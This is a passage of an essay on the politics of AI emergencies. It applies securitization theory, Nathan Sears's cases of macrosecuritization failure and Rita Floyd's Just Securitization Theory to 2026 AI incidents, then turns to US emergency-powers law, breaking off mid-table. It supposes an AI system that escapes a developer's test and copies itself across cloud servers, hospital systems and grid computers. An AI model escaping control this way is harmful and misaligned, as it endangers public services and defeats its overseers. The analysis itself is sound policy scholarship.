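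Sanders used the language of emergency to ask for ordinary legislation, and his position explains most of that choice. As a senator in the minority, he couldn't schedule a bill or command an agency, but he could attract attention, and emergency language was a way to get his proposals considered ahead of other business. His allies were about to take over both chambers, and Gioino notes that Sanders himself was set to lead the Senate's health and labour committee, which would let him hold hearings on AI.

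This use of the word "emergency" is hard to fit into securitization theory. Sanders claimed there was a threat to survival but did not ask to bypass the normal rules of lawmaking. Trump came close to doing the reverse, denying the threat while asking people to trust one man's judgement instead of new rules. Searching their speeches for the word "emergency" would therefore wrongly suggest that Sanders was the one trying to leave ordinary politics.

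### Australia, Britain, the European Union and China

Australia had the strongest claim to be a victim because a foreign company's product had entered a government system. A prime minister could describe that as an attack on national sovereignty. Disclosing the incident publicly also lets parliament and voters ask what the government had done to prevent it, and requires no special powers.

British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the idea. According to Sanders, Burnham also said there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The pact could become part of a macrosecuritization because Burnham's referent object is humanity, but negotiating a treaty is normal politics.

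The European Union had less need to improvise because the AI Act's recall powers backed Ursula von der Leyen's offer of talks in September. A regulator with such powers can respond to a shock without anyone declaring an emergency, provided it is willing to use them.

China's reaction was divided. In September, its spy chief gave a rare warning that AI could threaten the Communist Party's control, a claim about the regime's survival. On the same day, the foreign ministry complained that "fearmongering" and vicious competition would disrupt global governance of AI. Chinese officials could therefore treat AI as a danger at home while criticising Americans for warning about it.

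### Three readings of the response

On the simplest reading, securitization failed. According to Ya Libnan, there were no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay. Polls that month showed that the public was worried, but the president and the speaker of the House, whose formal support mattered most, did not accept that AI itself threatened survival. The shock may also have been too small, since nothing in 2026 resembled the September 11 attacks or the first weeks of Covid-19.

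This reading is flawed because hardly anyone attempted a full securitizing move. Amodei, Altman and Sanders all warned of terrible danger but asked mainly for rules. The effort that stalled in the autumn was to regulate AI, and the new Congress can take it up again in January.

A second reading is that securitization succeeded, with China as the threat. This would explain why Trump and Clayton responded to reports of rogue agents by stressing the need to be first, and why Johnson gave China as his reason for rejecting a moratorium. But the incidents did not create the argument for staying ahead of China, which was already common before the Hugging Face breach. The administration's conduct also fits this reading poorly. In November, after a scandal over suspected Chinese intelligence activity around Nvidia, legislators from both parties criticised how loosely officials had policed chip sales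 to China. A government that believed its survival depended on keeping ahead of China would probably have guarded the chips more carefully. The China argument mostly led to inaction on safety rules, which is within the bounds of ordinary politics.

On the third reading, securitization is proceeding through administration, as Bigo and Huysmans would expect. An intelligence chief now leads AI policy, the Pentagon's technology chief is designing the system for reporting incidents, and the Justice Department has centralised its cases. None of these changes required a speech presenting AI as a threat to survival. This reading fits the agencies' actions best, but it is easy to overstate. The force includes the head of a consumer-protection agency, is supposed to consult public interest groups and religious organisations, and had produced mostly voluntary commitments by early December. Security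 officials have clearly gained influence, but there is little public evidence so far that they have used it to bypass a rule in response to the incidents.

The timing also counts against a simple link between shocks and exceptional measures. The most exceptional measure of the year, the suspension of Fable 5, came a month before the Hugging Face breach, and the administration announced nothing comparable afterwards. Such measures may have depended more on officials having a convenient legal tool and a particular company to use it on than on public fear.

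Events in 2027 could separate the three readings.

| Reading | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Securitization failed | Someone with authority openly requests an exceptional power over AI, and Congress or the courts refuse it | Officials turn out to have used such powers privately since July |
| It succeeded, with China as the threat | Officials override a safety law or take control of a laboratory, citing China, and Congress accepts this | Congress passes safety rules despite the China argument, or the administration loosens chip exports |
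| It is proceeding through administration | The force becomes permanent, and companies obey unpublished instructions for fear of losing contracts or licences | Congress puts incident reporting in a statute, with a civilian regulator and a right of appeal |

The most revealing evidence would be records of the private dealings between officials and companies. If Clayton's instruction to Anthropic was a request the company could safely have ignored, the third reading is much weaker. If it came with a threat to suspend another model, the Fable episode was the start of a practice. Committee chairs who can subpoena documents could find out which it was.

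## Whether national rivalry defeats appeals to the safety of humanity

American officials responded to the AI incidents of 2026 partly by stressing that the country had to stay ahead of China. This response fits a pattern that Nathan Sears, who developed the idea of existential security, described in his 2023 doctoral thesis. He asked why states keep failing to act together against dangers that could destroy them all, and concluded that states tend to fear their rivals more than the common danger. If he was right, better evidence about the dangers of AI will not be enough for the great powers to reach an agreement, because they may still fear each other more.

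### Sears's ten cases

Sears died in March 2023, before he could turn the thesis into a book. In it, he sought to explain what its abstract, reproduced in the tribute *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, calls "macrosecuritization failure". Under the definition that Deogin quotes, this occurs when someone with a reasonable claim to be heard presents an issue as an existential threat to humanity and offers hope of survival through extraordinary action, but states then do too little "to reduce or neutralize the danger". This standard is stricter than the Copenhagen School's test of whether an audience accepts the claim. Governments could accept a warning and adopt an exceptional measure but still fail by Sears's standard because the measure was too weak.

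Sears studied threats that people could plausibly regard as dangers to all of humanity. Deogin lists ten cases on six subjects and counts four as at least partial successes.

| Subject | Sears's cases | Successes that Deogin names |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Control of atomic energy, proliferation, nuclear winter, prohibition of nuclear weapons | Proliferation, nuclear winter |
| Climate | Global warming, the climate emergency | None |
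| Biological weapons | Biological weapons | Biological weapons |
| Ozone layer | The ozone hole | The ozone hole |
| Biodiversity | Biodiversity loss | None |
| AI | Artificial intelligence | None |

Sears argues that because no world authority can act for humanity, the great powers decide together whether an appeal to humanity succeeds. In a separate paper he counted only China, Russia and the United States as great powers, because only they had national capabilities that could threaten human survival.

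In his thesis, Sears names three conditions that influence whether leaders think of humanity or of their own nation. The first is how stable the distribution of power is, since a state that expects to be overtaken has more reason to worry about its rivals. The second is which people at home influence the government, and what they want. The third is what political leaders believe about the danger. When these conditions favour a focus on the nation, Sears argues, leaders fear "the Other" more than the existential threat.

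Rivalry between great powers does not always defeat an appeal to the safety of humanity. The four successes all date from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union were rivals. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. Scientists warned of nuclear winter in the 1980s, and governments agreed to protect the ozone layer in 1987. It matters more whether leaders see the particular issue as part of the rivalry. Neither superpower expected refrigerants to give it an advantage over the other, and both gained from a treaty that stopped other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

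### The attempt to control atomic energy

The failed attempt to put atomic energy under international control is the case that best supports Sears. Some of the scientists who worked on the bomb saw the problem before the bomb was used. Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a set of teaching materials, cites a 1944 report that compared the coming world to a small room with two machine gunners in it. Whoever fired first would probably survive, so each would be tempted to fire.

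On 15 November 1945, three months after Hiroshima, President Harry Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada declared that there was no defence against atomic weapons and that civilization's survival required international control. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Struggling with The Bomb* (2025) quotes their aim of eliminating "national armaments of atomic weapons" under a system of effective safeguards. The United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission to work out how to achieve this.

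In March 1946, an American committee led by Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power authority, produced a plan for international control. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb, was its main author. The committee thought inspections alone would fail, because uranium and the plants that process it could be used for either power stations or bombs, and governments would have strong reasons to mislead inspectors. It proposed an international authority that would own the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants. Nations could still do safer work, such as research with small reactors. If a government seized the plants on its territory, other countries would know at once and have time to respond.

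Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan. Baruch added punishments for violators and insisted that no great power could use its Security Council veto to escape them. On 14 June 1946 he told the Commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead". Few macrosecuritizing moves are clearer, since Baruch claimed that humanity's survival was at stake and asked sovereign states to hand a strategic industry to an international body and give up their veto over penalties.

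The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about whether controls or disarmament should come first. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working, so the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its own bomb project while its rival was still armed. Five days after Baruch presented his plan, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty that would first ban the weapons and destroy existing stocks. A committee would then draft controls and sanctions. This would have required the United States to disarm before anyone could check what the Soviets were building. Deogin names this dispute as one of the key reasons for the failure.

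Both governments kept working on the bomb in the meantime. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, and the Americans tested two bombs in the Pacific in July 1946. That month Truman wrote to Baruch that the country should not throw away its gun until it was sure the rest of the world could not arm. At the end of December the Commission backed Baruch's approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote achieved nothing without Soviet consent, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

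All three of Sears's conditions were unfavourable. The war had just overturned the distribution of power, and one side had a weapon that the other lacked. The atomic scientists mostly began to campaign after the bomb was finished. By then, Deogin notes, they had lost much of their influence and access. Neither Truman nor Stalin would trust his country's safety to an international body before the other did.

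The case also shows that official declarations can mislead. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied the years from 1944 to 1951 and found that radical schemes for international control can attract broad support, though some of it may be shallow or cynical. Judging by official statements in late 1945, an observer would have thought that macrosecuritization was succeeding. Governments had acknowledged the danger but had not yet faced the sacrifices needed to act on it.

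### How a dangerous technology becomes locked in

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, builds on Sears's work but attributes less of the failure to rivalry. It identifies two mechanisms to explain how states came to adopt nuclear weapons and why they still have them.

Appeals to the safety of humanity can fail because people disagree about the threat while a technology is new. In 1945, for example, they disagreed about whether atomic weapons endangered all of humanity and whether they called for extraordinary measures. Many scientists and some politicians wanted international control or even a world government, but Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognised the danger, armed forces, alliances and military doctrines depended on the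 weapons. Scholars of technology call this the Collingridge dilemma. A society can change a technology most easily when it is new, but that is also when people know least about the harm it will do.

The other mechanism explains why states keep nuclear weapons even though their danger is now well known. Many people believe that these weapons make major wars rarer but would make the next one far worse. This tradeoff can look good to the people alive at any given time and still be terrible over the centuries.

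Nuclear deterrence could raise the average death toll from war and still give each successive president a good reason to keep the weapons, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that without nuclear weapons the chance of a major war would be 4 per cent a year, or one war every 25 years on average, roughly the pace of the first half of the twentieth century. Suppose also that deterrence cuts the chance to 1 per cent, but that a nuclear war would kill two billion people where a conventional one would kill 50 million. Deterrence then raises the average death toll from 2 million to 20 million a year, but it lowers the chance of war during a president's four-year term from 15 per cent to 4 per cent.

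The chance of at least one war in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the yearly chance. If *p* is 1 per cent, the chance of at least one war grows as follows.

| Period | Chance of at least one nuclear war |
|---|---|
| 4 years (a presidential term) | 4% |
| 25 years (a generation) | 22% |
| 50 years | 39% |
| 100 years | 63% |
| 200 years | 87% |

Every generation that gets through its 25 years safely leaves the next with the same 22 per cent risk and the same reasons for accepting it. People alive today enjoy most of the benefit, while much of the expected harm falls on other countries and on people not yet born.

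The article's author doubts that citizens are consciously making this selfish calculation. In surveys, many Americans and Russians have said that nuclear war has a sizable chance of killing them, but few call it one of their country's biggest problems. Howard Schuman and his colleagues suggested in 1986 that people saw nuclear war as a worry for the distant future, whereas unemployment was hurting them now, and that they felt they could do nothing about nuclear war. Uchaev and Kvartalnov, two scholars at a Moscow university, offer a similar explanation in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (2024). They find that policymakers tend to "eternalize" dangers such as nuclear war and climate change, a word that suggests treating them as permanent facts of life.

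The article concludes that reliance on nuclear weapons is "a recipe for catastrophe" in the long run. That conclusion depends on the yearly risk staying above some minimum. If states could halve the 1 per cent yearly risk every 25 years, the chance of a nuclear war would stay below 40 per cent however long they kept the weapons. That would still be a dreadful gamble, but disaster would no longer be inevitable. A defender of deterrence would therefore have to show that governments can keep making it safer, and a few decades without a nuclear war do not show that.

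### How far AI resembles the bomb

The author thinks both mechanisms are likely to apply to climate engineering and only "possibly" to AI. Disagreement about the threat plainly applies to AI, since American politicians still dispute whether superintelligence is dangerous at all while companies keep building AI. The political scientist Florian Rabitz gives a reason to expect weak agreements at this stage. When a technology is new, governments find it hard to cooperate because they are uncertain about its effects and differ greatly in what they can do with it. Cooperation becomes easier with time, but by then societies depend on the technology, which limits what an agreement can change.

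Superintelligence is less like nuclear deterrence in the risk that each generation passes on to the next. Bostrom distinguishes a state risk, which lasts as long as people remain in a dangerous situation, from a transition risk, which ends once they have got through a dangerous change. Nuclear deterrence is a state risk. Many people regard superintelligence as a transition risk, because the danger would be over if its developers made it safe. If they are right, it makes little sense to add up small yearly risks from superintelligence over centuries.

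The article gives two reasons to doubt this. Making AI safe may be a long and messy job, more like curing all disease than curing polio, and a solution that works for one generation of systems may not work for later ones. The article also borrows an image from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. In this image, companies are climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings them five times as much money, but the top rung explodes and nobody knows where it is, so one more step can always look worthwhile. The image assumes that there is a top rung and that nobody can see it coming, and AI experts disagree on both points.

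AI also differs from the bomb in that it earns money through daily use, while a nuclear weapon serves its purpose unused and hardly anyone outside government would miss it. Far more people would therefore resist giving up AI, and lock-in could come faster. But a superintelligence that escaped control could harm the country that built it, a worry Stalin did not have about his own bomb, so even a selfish government has a reason to be careful.

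Timing may also favour AI diplomacy. Deogin points out that superintelligence does not exist yet, so nobody would have to hand one over, whereas the Americans would have had to hand over their bombs in 1946. This removes the worst part of the quarrel between Baruch and Gromyko. A milder version would remain, because a country ahead in chips and models would have to stop while it was winning, and a country behind would have to accept staying behind.

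### When national measures protect everyone

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells accept much of Sears's account but argue that national securitization can also help humanity. Following Buzan and Wæver, they distinguish between states that fear each other and states that fear the same thing. When states fear the same thing, a measure one government takes for its own protection can make foreigners safer too.

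Their main example is the use of AI to develop biological weapons. A government that feared an attack on its own people might make AI companies limit what their models can do in biology, or tighten the checks on orders for dangerous DNA sequences. Even if it cared only about its own people, these measures would help protect people abroad, because a terrorist who couldn't get help from that country's models would be less dangerous everywhere. Other governments might do the same for their own reasons, since none of them wants private groups to have weapons of mass destruction.

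Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells extend the argument to measures aimed directly at a rival. If the United States made its leading laboratories guard their model weights against Chinese spies, the weights would also be harder for criminals and terrorists to steal. They add that getting one state to act is usually easier than starting a multilateral negotiation, so national measures can be a first step towards common ones.

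Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells find a precedent in the history of biological weapons. States first gave up their programmes because they judged that this served their own security, and only later negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States ended its offensive programme in 1969, partly to discourage its adversaries from acquiring such weapons. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think this lowered the risk of biological attack worldwide.

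The precedent supports them only in part. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its own programme, and the treaty had no inspection system that might have caught it. The United States did restrain itself out of national calculation, but this did not restrain its main rival. It also gave up relatively little, because it already had nuclear weapons and its generals had long doubted that germs would be much use on a battlefield, a doubt few officials have about AI.

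The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they apply to different measures. Guarding model weights and screening DNA orders put a country at little or no disadvantage in a race, so someone who fears China and someone who fears for humanity can both support them. The leader would, however, lose its lead by pausing. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells themselves expect national securitization to do harm when governments care most about beating a rival. It could push states to militarize AI, spend more on the race and take fewer precautions, or even attack a competitor's data centres. National fear may therefore produce much useful protection without the restraint that Sears had in mind.

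### Whether rivalry or doubt did the damage

The ten cases are a small sample, and they are not independent. Four concern nuclear weapons and two concern the climate. The failure to control atomic energy in 1946 helped create the later problems of proliferation and prohibition, so counting all three as separate tests overstates the evidence.

Sears's claim that an appeal to humanity fails when the national story prevails among the great powers also risks being circular. A researcher who decides which story prevailed by looking at what governments finally did will always confirm it. The solution is to judge the two stories by letters, speeches and minutes written before the outcome, and then see whether that judgment predicts it. This can be hard, as the atomic case shows, because the declaration of November 1945 suggested success, while Truman's letter to Baruch eight months later suggested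 failure.

Even where the national security framing clearly prevailed, doubt about the threat may have helped defeat appeals to humanity's safety. The United States had only a handful of atomic bombs in 1946, so the claim that they endangered all of civilization was still a forecast. Sears allows for this by including leaders' beliefs about the danger among his three conditions. But if doubt is the main obstacle, scientists should work on better evidence, whereas if rivalry is, diplomats should work on trust and inspection.

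Hydrogen bombs removed most of the doubt in the 1950s, yet the superpowers went on to build more than 60,000 warheads between them, which counts against doubt as the whole explanation. A defender of the lock-in article could reply that the weapons were already entrenched by then, which may be true but is hard to prove wrong. However, the fright both governments felt during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 made modest cooperation possible. Within a year they agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests, though they were still rivals.

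Climate change suggests that rivalry is not the only obstacle. In the 1990s the United States had no rival of comparable strength, and governments still did far too little to cut emissions. Deogin notes that interests opposed to action heavily outspent the climate scientists, especially in the early years. Sears's condition about influence at home explains this failure better than great-power rivalry does. The condition matters for AI too, because AI companies would have strong reasons to resist a halt even without competition from China.

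The evidence best supports a limited version of Sears's claim. Rivalry tends to block agreements that would make a country give up an advantage before it can check what the other side is doing. It is a much smaller obstacle to agreements that don't change the balance of power, and some attempts at agreement fail largely for other reasons.

### The American and Chinese dialogue on AI

The dialogue on AI that the United States and China announced in September 2026 tests that version. An agreement to talk is weak evidence of success. The 1945 declaration went much further, since its signatories wanted to abolish national atomic arsenals, and it still failed.

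The Chinese and American governments do not yet seem to fear the same thing, since China's spy chief worries about the Communist Party's control and Trump worries about losing to China. An appeal to humanity from either side would also need careful reading, because such talk can serve a government's standing as well as its safety. *Chinese Macrosecuritization* examines how security talk on behalf of humanity has affected China's domestic and international politics.

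But both countries have computer networks that an escaped agent could damage, and both have reason to keep terrorists from using AI to make a pathogen. If the dialogue leads to prompt warnings about escaped agents or common safeguards on biological models, that will support Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells. A harder test, for Sears's claim, is whether either government will accept limits on training its most powerful models, and inspections to verify them, while it still believes it could win.

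## When exceptional measures against AI would be justified

A government that cannot agree with its rivals on limits to AI may still face an AI emergency at home and have to decide whether to break its own rules. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde explain how people come to accept exceptional measures, but not when they should accept them. Wæver's general preference for desecuritization offers little guidance to an official facing a real danger. Rita Floyd's Just Securitization Theory, set out in *The Morality of Security*, gives conditions under which exceptional measures are justified.

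### Floyd's conditions

Floyd thinks emergency measures are sometimes permissible, for example against a highly lethal infectious disease. To decide when they are justified, she drew on the just war tradition, which has different rules for starting, fighting and ending a war. Her *Symposium introduction*, part of a 2022 exchange with four critics, lists eleven conditions.

| Stage | Condition | What Floyd requires |
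|---|---|---|
| Beginning | Just reason | A real and sufficiently probable threat to the survival or essential character of people, a political or social order, an ecosystem or a species |
| Beginning | Just referent object | Something that meets basic human needs (people themselves always qualify) |
| Beginning | Right intention | A sincere aim of protecting that referent object |
| Beginning | Proportionality | More expected good than harm, counting only the good of removing the threat |
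| Beginning | Chances of success | Better prospects than less harmful alternatives |
| Conduct | Proportionality | Appropriate measures that address only this threat |
| Conduct | Necessity | Effective measures that do the least overall harm |
| Conduct | Discrimination | Respect for a limited number of human rights |
| Ending | Timing | An end once the threat is gone, or at once if the securitization was unjust |
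| Ending | Action | Ideally a public announcement, and an immediate end to the measures |
| Ending | Long-term aim | Repair work that makes a new securitization less likely |

Floyd defines exceptional measures as those that most reasonable people would reject in normal times, largely because of the harm they do. Paul Roe objected that this definition ignores how a government reaches its decisions, since a legislature can debate a measure at length and still approve something violent. A government could also satisfy all eleven of Floyd's conditions while bypassing ordinary politics entirely, because she requires neither a legitimate authority nor the audience's consent. She argues that groups other than states can securitize an issue, and that the conditions on intention and the referent object already guard against leaders who act for their own benefit.

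### Permission and obligation

A government that meets the first five conditions may take exceptional measures, but it does not have to. Floyd (2024) argues in *When Is Securitization Morally Required?* that the obligation arises only after less harmful measures have failed. She compares some exceptional measures taken before that point to a nurse's decision to work twelve hours instead of eight so that a colleague can attend a funeral, which is good but not morally required.

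Floyd permits a government to use emergency measures if it has a good forecast that they will work better than ordinary ones. She wants stronger proof before she requires a government to use them, and that proof usually comes from trying the alternatives first. She makes an exception when ordinary measures would clearly fail, as when missiles are in the air and it is too late for diplomacy. Trying ordinary measures first can also shrink the problem and save emergency resources for other threats.

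Some philosophers reject this gap between permission and obligation. Kieran Oberman argues that no just war is optional, because a government must fight unless the war would impose impermissible burdens on its people. It does seem odd that a government may choose something worse when emergency action is the best option. Floyd replies that free choice has moral value, so long as every option would work reasonably well and none is far better than the rest. But if a danger from AI spreads so fast that ordinary measures have little chance of working, her own reasoning implies that emergency measures are almost always obligatory when they are permitted.

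In E-International Relations' *Interview*, she applied the distinction to the first British lockdown. She thought the lockdown was permissible in March and April 2020, but that the government could also have tried voluntary shielding first. If shielding had failed, she argued, a lockdown would have become obligatory. She thought the lockdown probably became disproportionate later, as the damage to the economy and to patients with other illnesses grew.

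### A 30-day takeover of data centres

In *Solar geoengineering*, Floyd (2023) extended this approach to a technology that could cool the planet. No one appears to have applied her conditions to AI, so the case and judgements that follow are not hers.

Suppose an AI system has escaped from a developer's test and is copying itself between servers owned by four cloud companies. Two hospitals have lost access to their records, and engineers have found copies on computers that help run the electricity grid. The government proposes to take control of the companies' data centres for 30 days, without waiting for a new law, so officials can isolate machines and delete the copies.

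To show that the threat is real in Floyd's sense, officials would need more than evidence of copying. They would need logs from more than one company, and tests on captured copies by people who work for neither the developer nor the agency seeking exceptional powers. They would also need grid engineers to judge whether the system could cut off electricity for long enough to endanger many lives. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face would probably not have met this condition, because nothing made public about it suggested a danger of that kind.

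Floyd's standard can include threats that are not lethal, such as a severe disabling illness or an attempt to turn a democracy into a dictatorship. According to *Security's Mission Creep*, a Law & Liberty review of her later work, profound threats to livelihoods might count too. An official could try to stretch that to cover jobs lost to AI. Whether those losses qualify depends largely on how strictly people interpret Floyd's requirement that the harm be severe.

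The referent object is easier to settle. Hospital patients and people who need electricity qualify automatically, but a country's lead in AI qualifies only if officials can show which people would suffer if it were lost. Writing about Covid-19, Floyd similarly doubted that a surge of patients threatened the National Health Service itself and thought the people in danger were those who would go without care.

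Intention is harder to prove. Floyd found it easy to believe that the British government was sincere because a lockdown brought it few, if any, benefits, whereas a government that seized data centres would gain control of some of the most valuable computers in the country. Internal messages and the draft order could provide evidence of sincerity. If the order let officials copy the companies' models for military use, or spared a company that was friendly with the president, that would suggest another motive. Judge Rita Lin's finding that the designation of Anthropic was unlawful retaliation shows that courts can sometimes uncover such motives.

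To judge whether the takeover was proportionate, officials would need a list of who depends on the data centres, since banks, pharmacies and other hospitals might all lose services. The harm would grow each day, so a takeover that was proportionate for three days might not be for 30. Officials would therefore have to repeat the assessment, as Floyd recommends for lockdowns.

The chances of success depend first on where the copies are. If most of them run abroad or on private computers, seizing these data centres would achieve little. Officials would also have to do better than the companies' own engineers, who know the machines and have strong reasons to remove the copies. The main alternatives are asking companies to isolate infected servers voluntarily and seeking court orders against any that refuse. Floyd accepts a small chance of success if every less harmful option has a smaller one,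 but a nearly hopeless seizure that endangered patients would be disproportionate.

On these facts, the measures' chance of success is probably the weakest part of the government's case. The case would be much stronger if one company hid the spread or refused to disconnect its servers, which is easy to imagine given the slow disclosures of 2026.

If the government tried cooperation first, it would have to decide how long to wait. Floyd offers no formula, but she wants a period long enough for ordinary measures to fail and short enough not to endanger people needlessly. She puts this at days or weeks for an outbreak of dengue fever and perhaps 18 months or more for climate policy. For a self-copying system it could be hours, since 1,000 copies that doubled every six hours would become 256,000 in two days. Once cooperation had clearly failed, the takeover would be obligatory if the other conditions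 still held. Floyd (2024), in *States and the Obligation to Securitize*, says that a state's duty to protect people on its own territory is then overriding.

Even when obliged to act, officials would still have to follow the rules of conduct. They could isolate infected machines but not read customers' files out of curiosity or search for evidence of unrelated crimes. If disconnecting one row of servers would be enough, they should not switch off the whole building. They would need to record every machine they touched so that others could check their actions.

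The takeover would have to end when the threat did, even if that was on day nine. Nobody could prove that every dormant copy was gone, so officials should say in advance what would count as the end, such as a week of scans that found no new copy. Once that condition was met, they would announce the handover. Repair work might include compensation and stronger safeguards at the developer.

Removing officials from the buildings might not be enough. Fiona de Londras, a law professor, points out that 17 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United Nations Security Council obliged every member state to change its criminal law on terrorist financing. The changes had no end date, and she thinks the institutions that grew up around them have made desecuritization almost impossible. Floyd concedes that her theory covers only exceptional measures, not security policies that have become routine.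 Monitoring software installed during the 30 days and left in place could become routine in the same way.

### Acting before the evidence is complete

In this case everyone can see the copies, but experts would disagree about what the system could do with them. They disagree even more about future systems. Published estimates of the existential risk from AI range from a small fraction of one per cent to near certainty.

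Floyd counts a threat as real if the available evidence gives people decisive reason to believe it is. She does not require that they know all the relevant facts, which is possible only with hindsight, if at all. Governments already rely on evidence in this way when they use population forecasts to plan roads and schools. A government that acted on good evidence and turned out to be wrong would not have acted unjustly, but a government would be to blame if its evidence fell short because it had not looked properly.

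Some writers give reasons to act early. Kolt (2024) uses the term "algorithmic black swans" for large social harms from unsafe AI. These are hard to predict because new capabilities can appear without warning, so decisive evidence might arrive only after copies of a dangerous system had spread too far to remove. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues from the human right to life that states should take precautions against AI catastrophes. These are good arguments for passing testing and shutdown rules through ordinary legislation before a crisis. They give weaker support for seizing property during one, when a mistake does immediate harm.

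Low standards of proof also have a bad record. E-International Relations' *Catastrophic Futures, Precarious Presents & Temporal Politics of (In)security* links the exceptional politics after September 2001 to governments adopting pre-emption as a reason for security measures. Roe's example is the invasion of Iraq, which its supporters justified partly by arguing that Iraqi weapons might one day reach terrorists, a claim that is very hard to disprove. Companies can exploit poorly supported claims too. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) argues that people routinely invoke the supposed uniqueness of AI to justify weakening or suspending ordinary legal obligations.

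A simple calculation, which is not Floyd's, shows why proportionality cannot do all the work. Let *p* be the chance of a catastrophe without the takeover, *H* the number of people it would kill, *e* the share of the risk that the takeover would remove, and *C* the number of people the takeover itself would kill. The expected benefit exceeds the harm when

*p* × *e* × *H* > *C*, or *p* > *C* / (*e* × *H*).

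Suppose the takeover would cost 200 lives by disrupting hospitals and would halve the risk. If the catastrophe would kill 100,000 people, the takeover is worthwhile when *p* is above one in 250. If it would kill eight billion, *p* need only be above one in 20 million. Nobody can tell odds like that from zero, so almost any measure would look proportionate to someone who feared extinction. Floyd prevents this by also requiring that the threat be sufficiently probable. But she gives no number for "sufficiently" in her list, and experts on AI would argue over what it should be.

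Rataj (2022), in *Beyond Floyd's Just Securitization Theory*, makes the related argument that Floyd does not account for how hard it is to evaluate threats when states have to guess at one another's capabilities and intentions. The criticism applies well to AI, since engineers can test what a system can do more easily than they can find out what it is trying to do. Rataj wants scholars to return to studying how speakers, audiences and power relations shape moral claims. That would help explain why people accepted a takeover, but officials would still need a way to decide whether to order one.

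Floyd offers a procedure for a narrower dispute, in which a government and most of civil society disagree about whether ordinary measures have failed. The government should publicly weigh the reasons and evidence on each side, as a reasonable person would. Officials could use the same procedure to decide whether a threat is real, showing details that would help an attacker only to independent experts. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 would not have met this standard, because the government published no evidence. Officials could also match the length of a measure to the strength of the evidence. For example, they could act for three days on preliminary findings, but produce better ones before keeping the data centres for 30 days.

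### Whether the theory makes emergencies respectable

Roe describes Floyd as trying to "legitimise" harm and points out that much security policy does no harm. It can manage a danger or remove its causes. The worry is that a minister could tick each condition on Floyd's list and declare the seizure of the data centres just. Ian Loader, a criminologist, doubts that officials would consult the list. He thinks that in a panic they would say there was no time, or deny that they were doing anything exceptional. The Commerce Department's use of an export licence to take Fable offline shows that an exceptional measure can look routine on paper.

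Floyd answers that emergencies often leave more time than people think. In Britain, two weeks passed between Boris Johnson's first request that people with symptoms stay at home and the legal start of the lockdown. On respectability, she replies that leaders also abuse the principles of just war, but those principles still give critics a shared basis for holding leaders to account. She hopes journalists and the public will use her conditions in the same way. Opponents of the data-centre takeover could do so by asking where the copies were and why the companies could not remove them.

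Her reply is persuasive for dangers that outsiders can investigate. Journalists can visit a border or count the dead in an epidemic, but in an AI emergency the developer and the security agencies might hold most of the evidence. Unless they released it, the public would know which conditions had to be met but could not check whether they had been.

Floyd's theory does not require those who take exceptional measures to have legitimate authority, which causes a further problem. The philosopher Jessica Wolfendale used the theory to examine whether African Americans may resist white supremacy by exceptional means when the state has failed to protect them. Her case shows that the theory can serve people without power. But a small group convinced that superintelligence will kill everyone could use the same reasoning to defend sabotaging a data centre. They would struggle to show that the threat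 was probable enough, or that sabotage would work better than legislation, but they would be judging their own case. Floyd accepts that a theory of less drastic security measures would have to give consent a larger place, and seizing or destroying a data centre seems to need consent at least as much.

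## Whether emergency control over AI would return to democratic hands

Floyd's theory requires a government to end exceptional measures as soon as the threat is gone, but it provides no way to make officials comply. Desecuritization might follow a crisis, or emergency control might become the normal way to govern AI. If a president had seized data centres or taken control of AI models during the crisis, the outcome would depend on who could legally stop him and how many votes they needed. American law matters most because so many leading AI companies are American.

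### How an American emergency begins

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 does not define an emergency and leaves the decision to the president, so Bernie Sanders's declaration in the Senate had no legal force. The president can declare an emergency without a vote in Congress, by sending it a proclamation and publishing that proclamation in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026) explains that the proclamation has no legal effect until the president also names the laws that he and his officials intend to use.

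The Act itself grants no emergency powers. Declaring an emergency lets the president use powers in other laws, which cover matters as minor as the disposal of garbage at sea, according to The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*. The Brennan Center for Justice, a progressive law and policy organisation, spent two years studying these laws. WBHM's *Trump is invoking emergency powers at a record rate* reports that the Center's list contains about 150 powers, many of which no president has ever used. Most of the powers on the list do not need the approval of Congress.

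Few of these laws have much to do with computers. The table includes the most likely candidate among them, along with two older laws that a president might use in the same crisis.

| Law | What the president must declare | What he could do to an AI company | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) | An emergency over a threat that comes in substantial part from abroad | Cut it off from foreign customers, investors or suppliers | Applies to dealings in which foreigners have an interest, and exempts much exchange of information |
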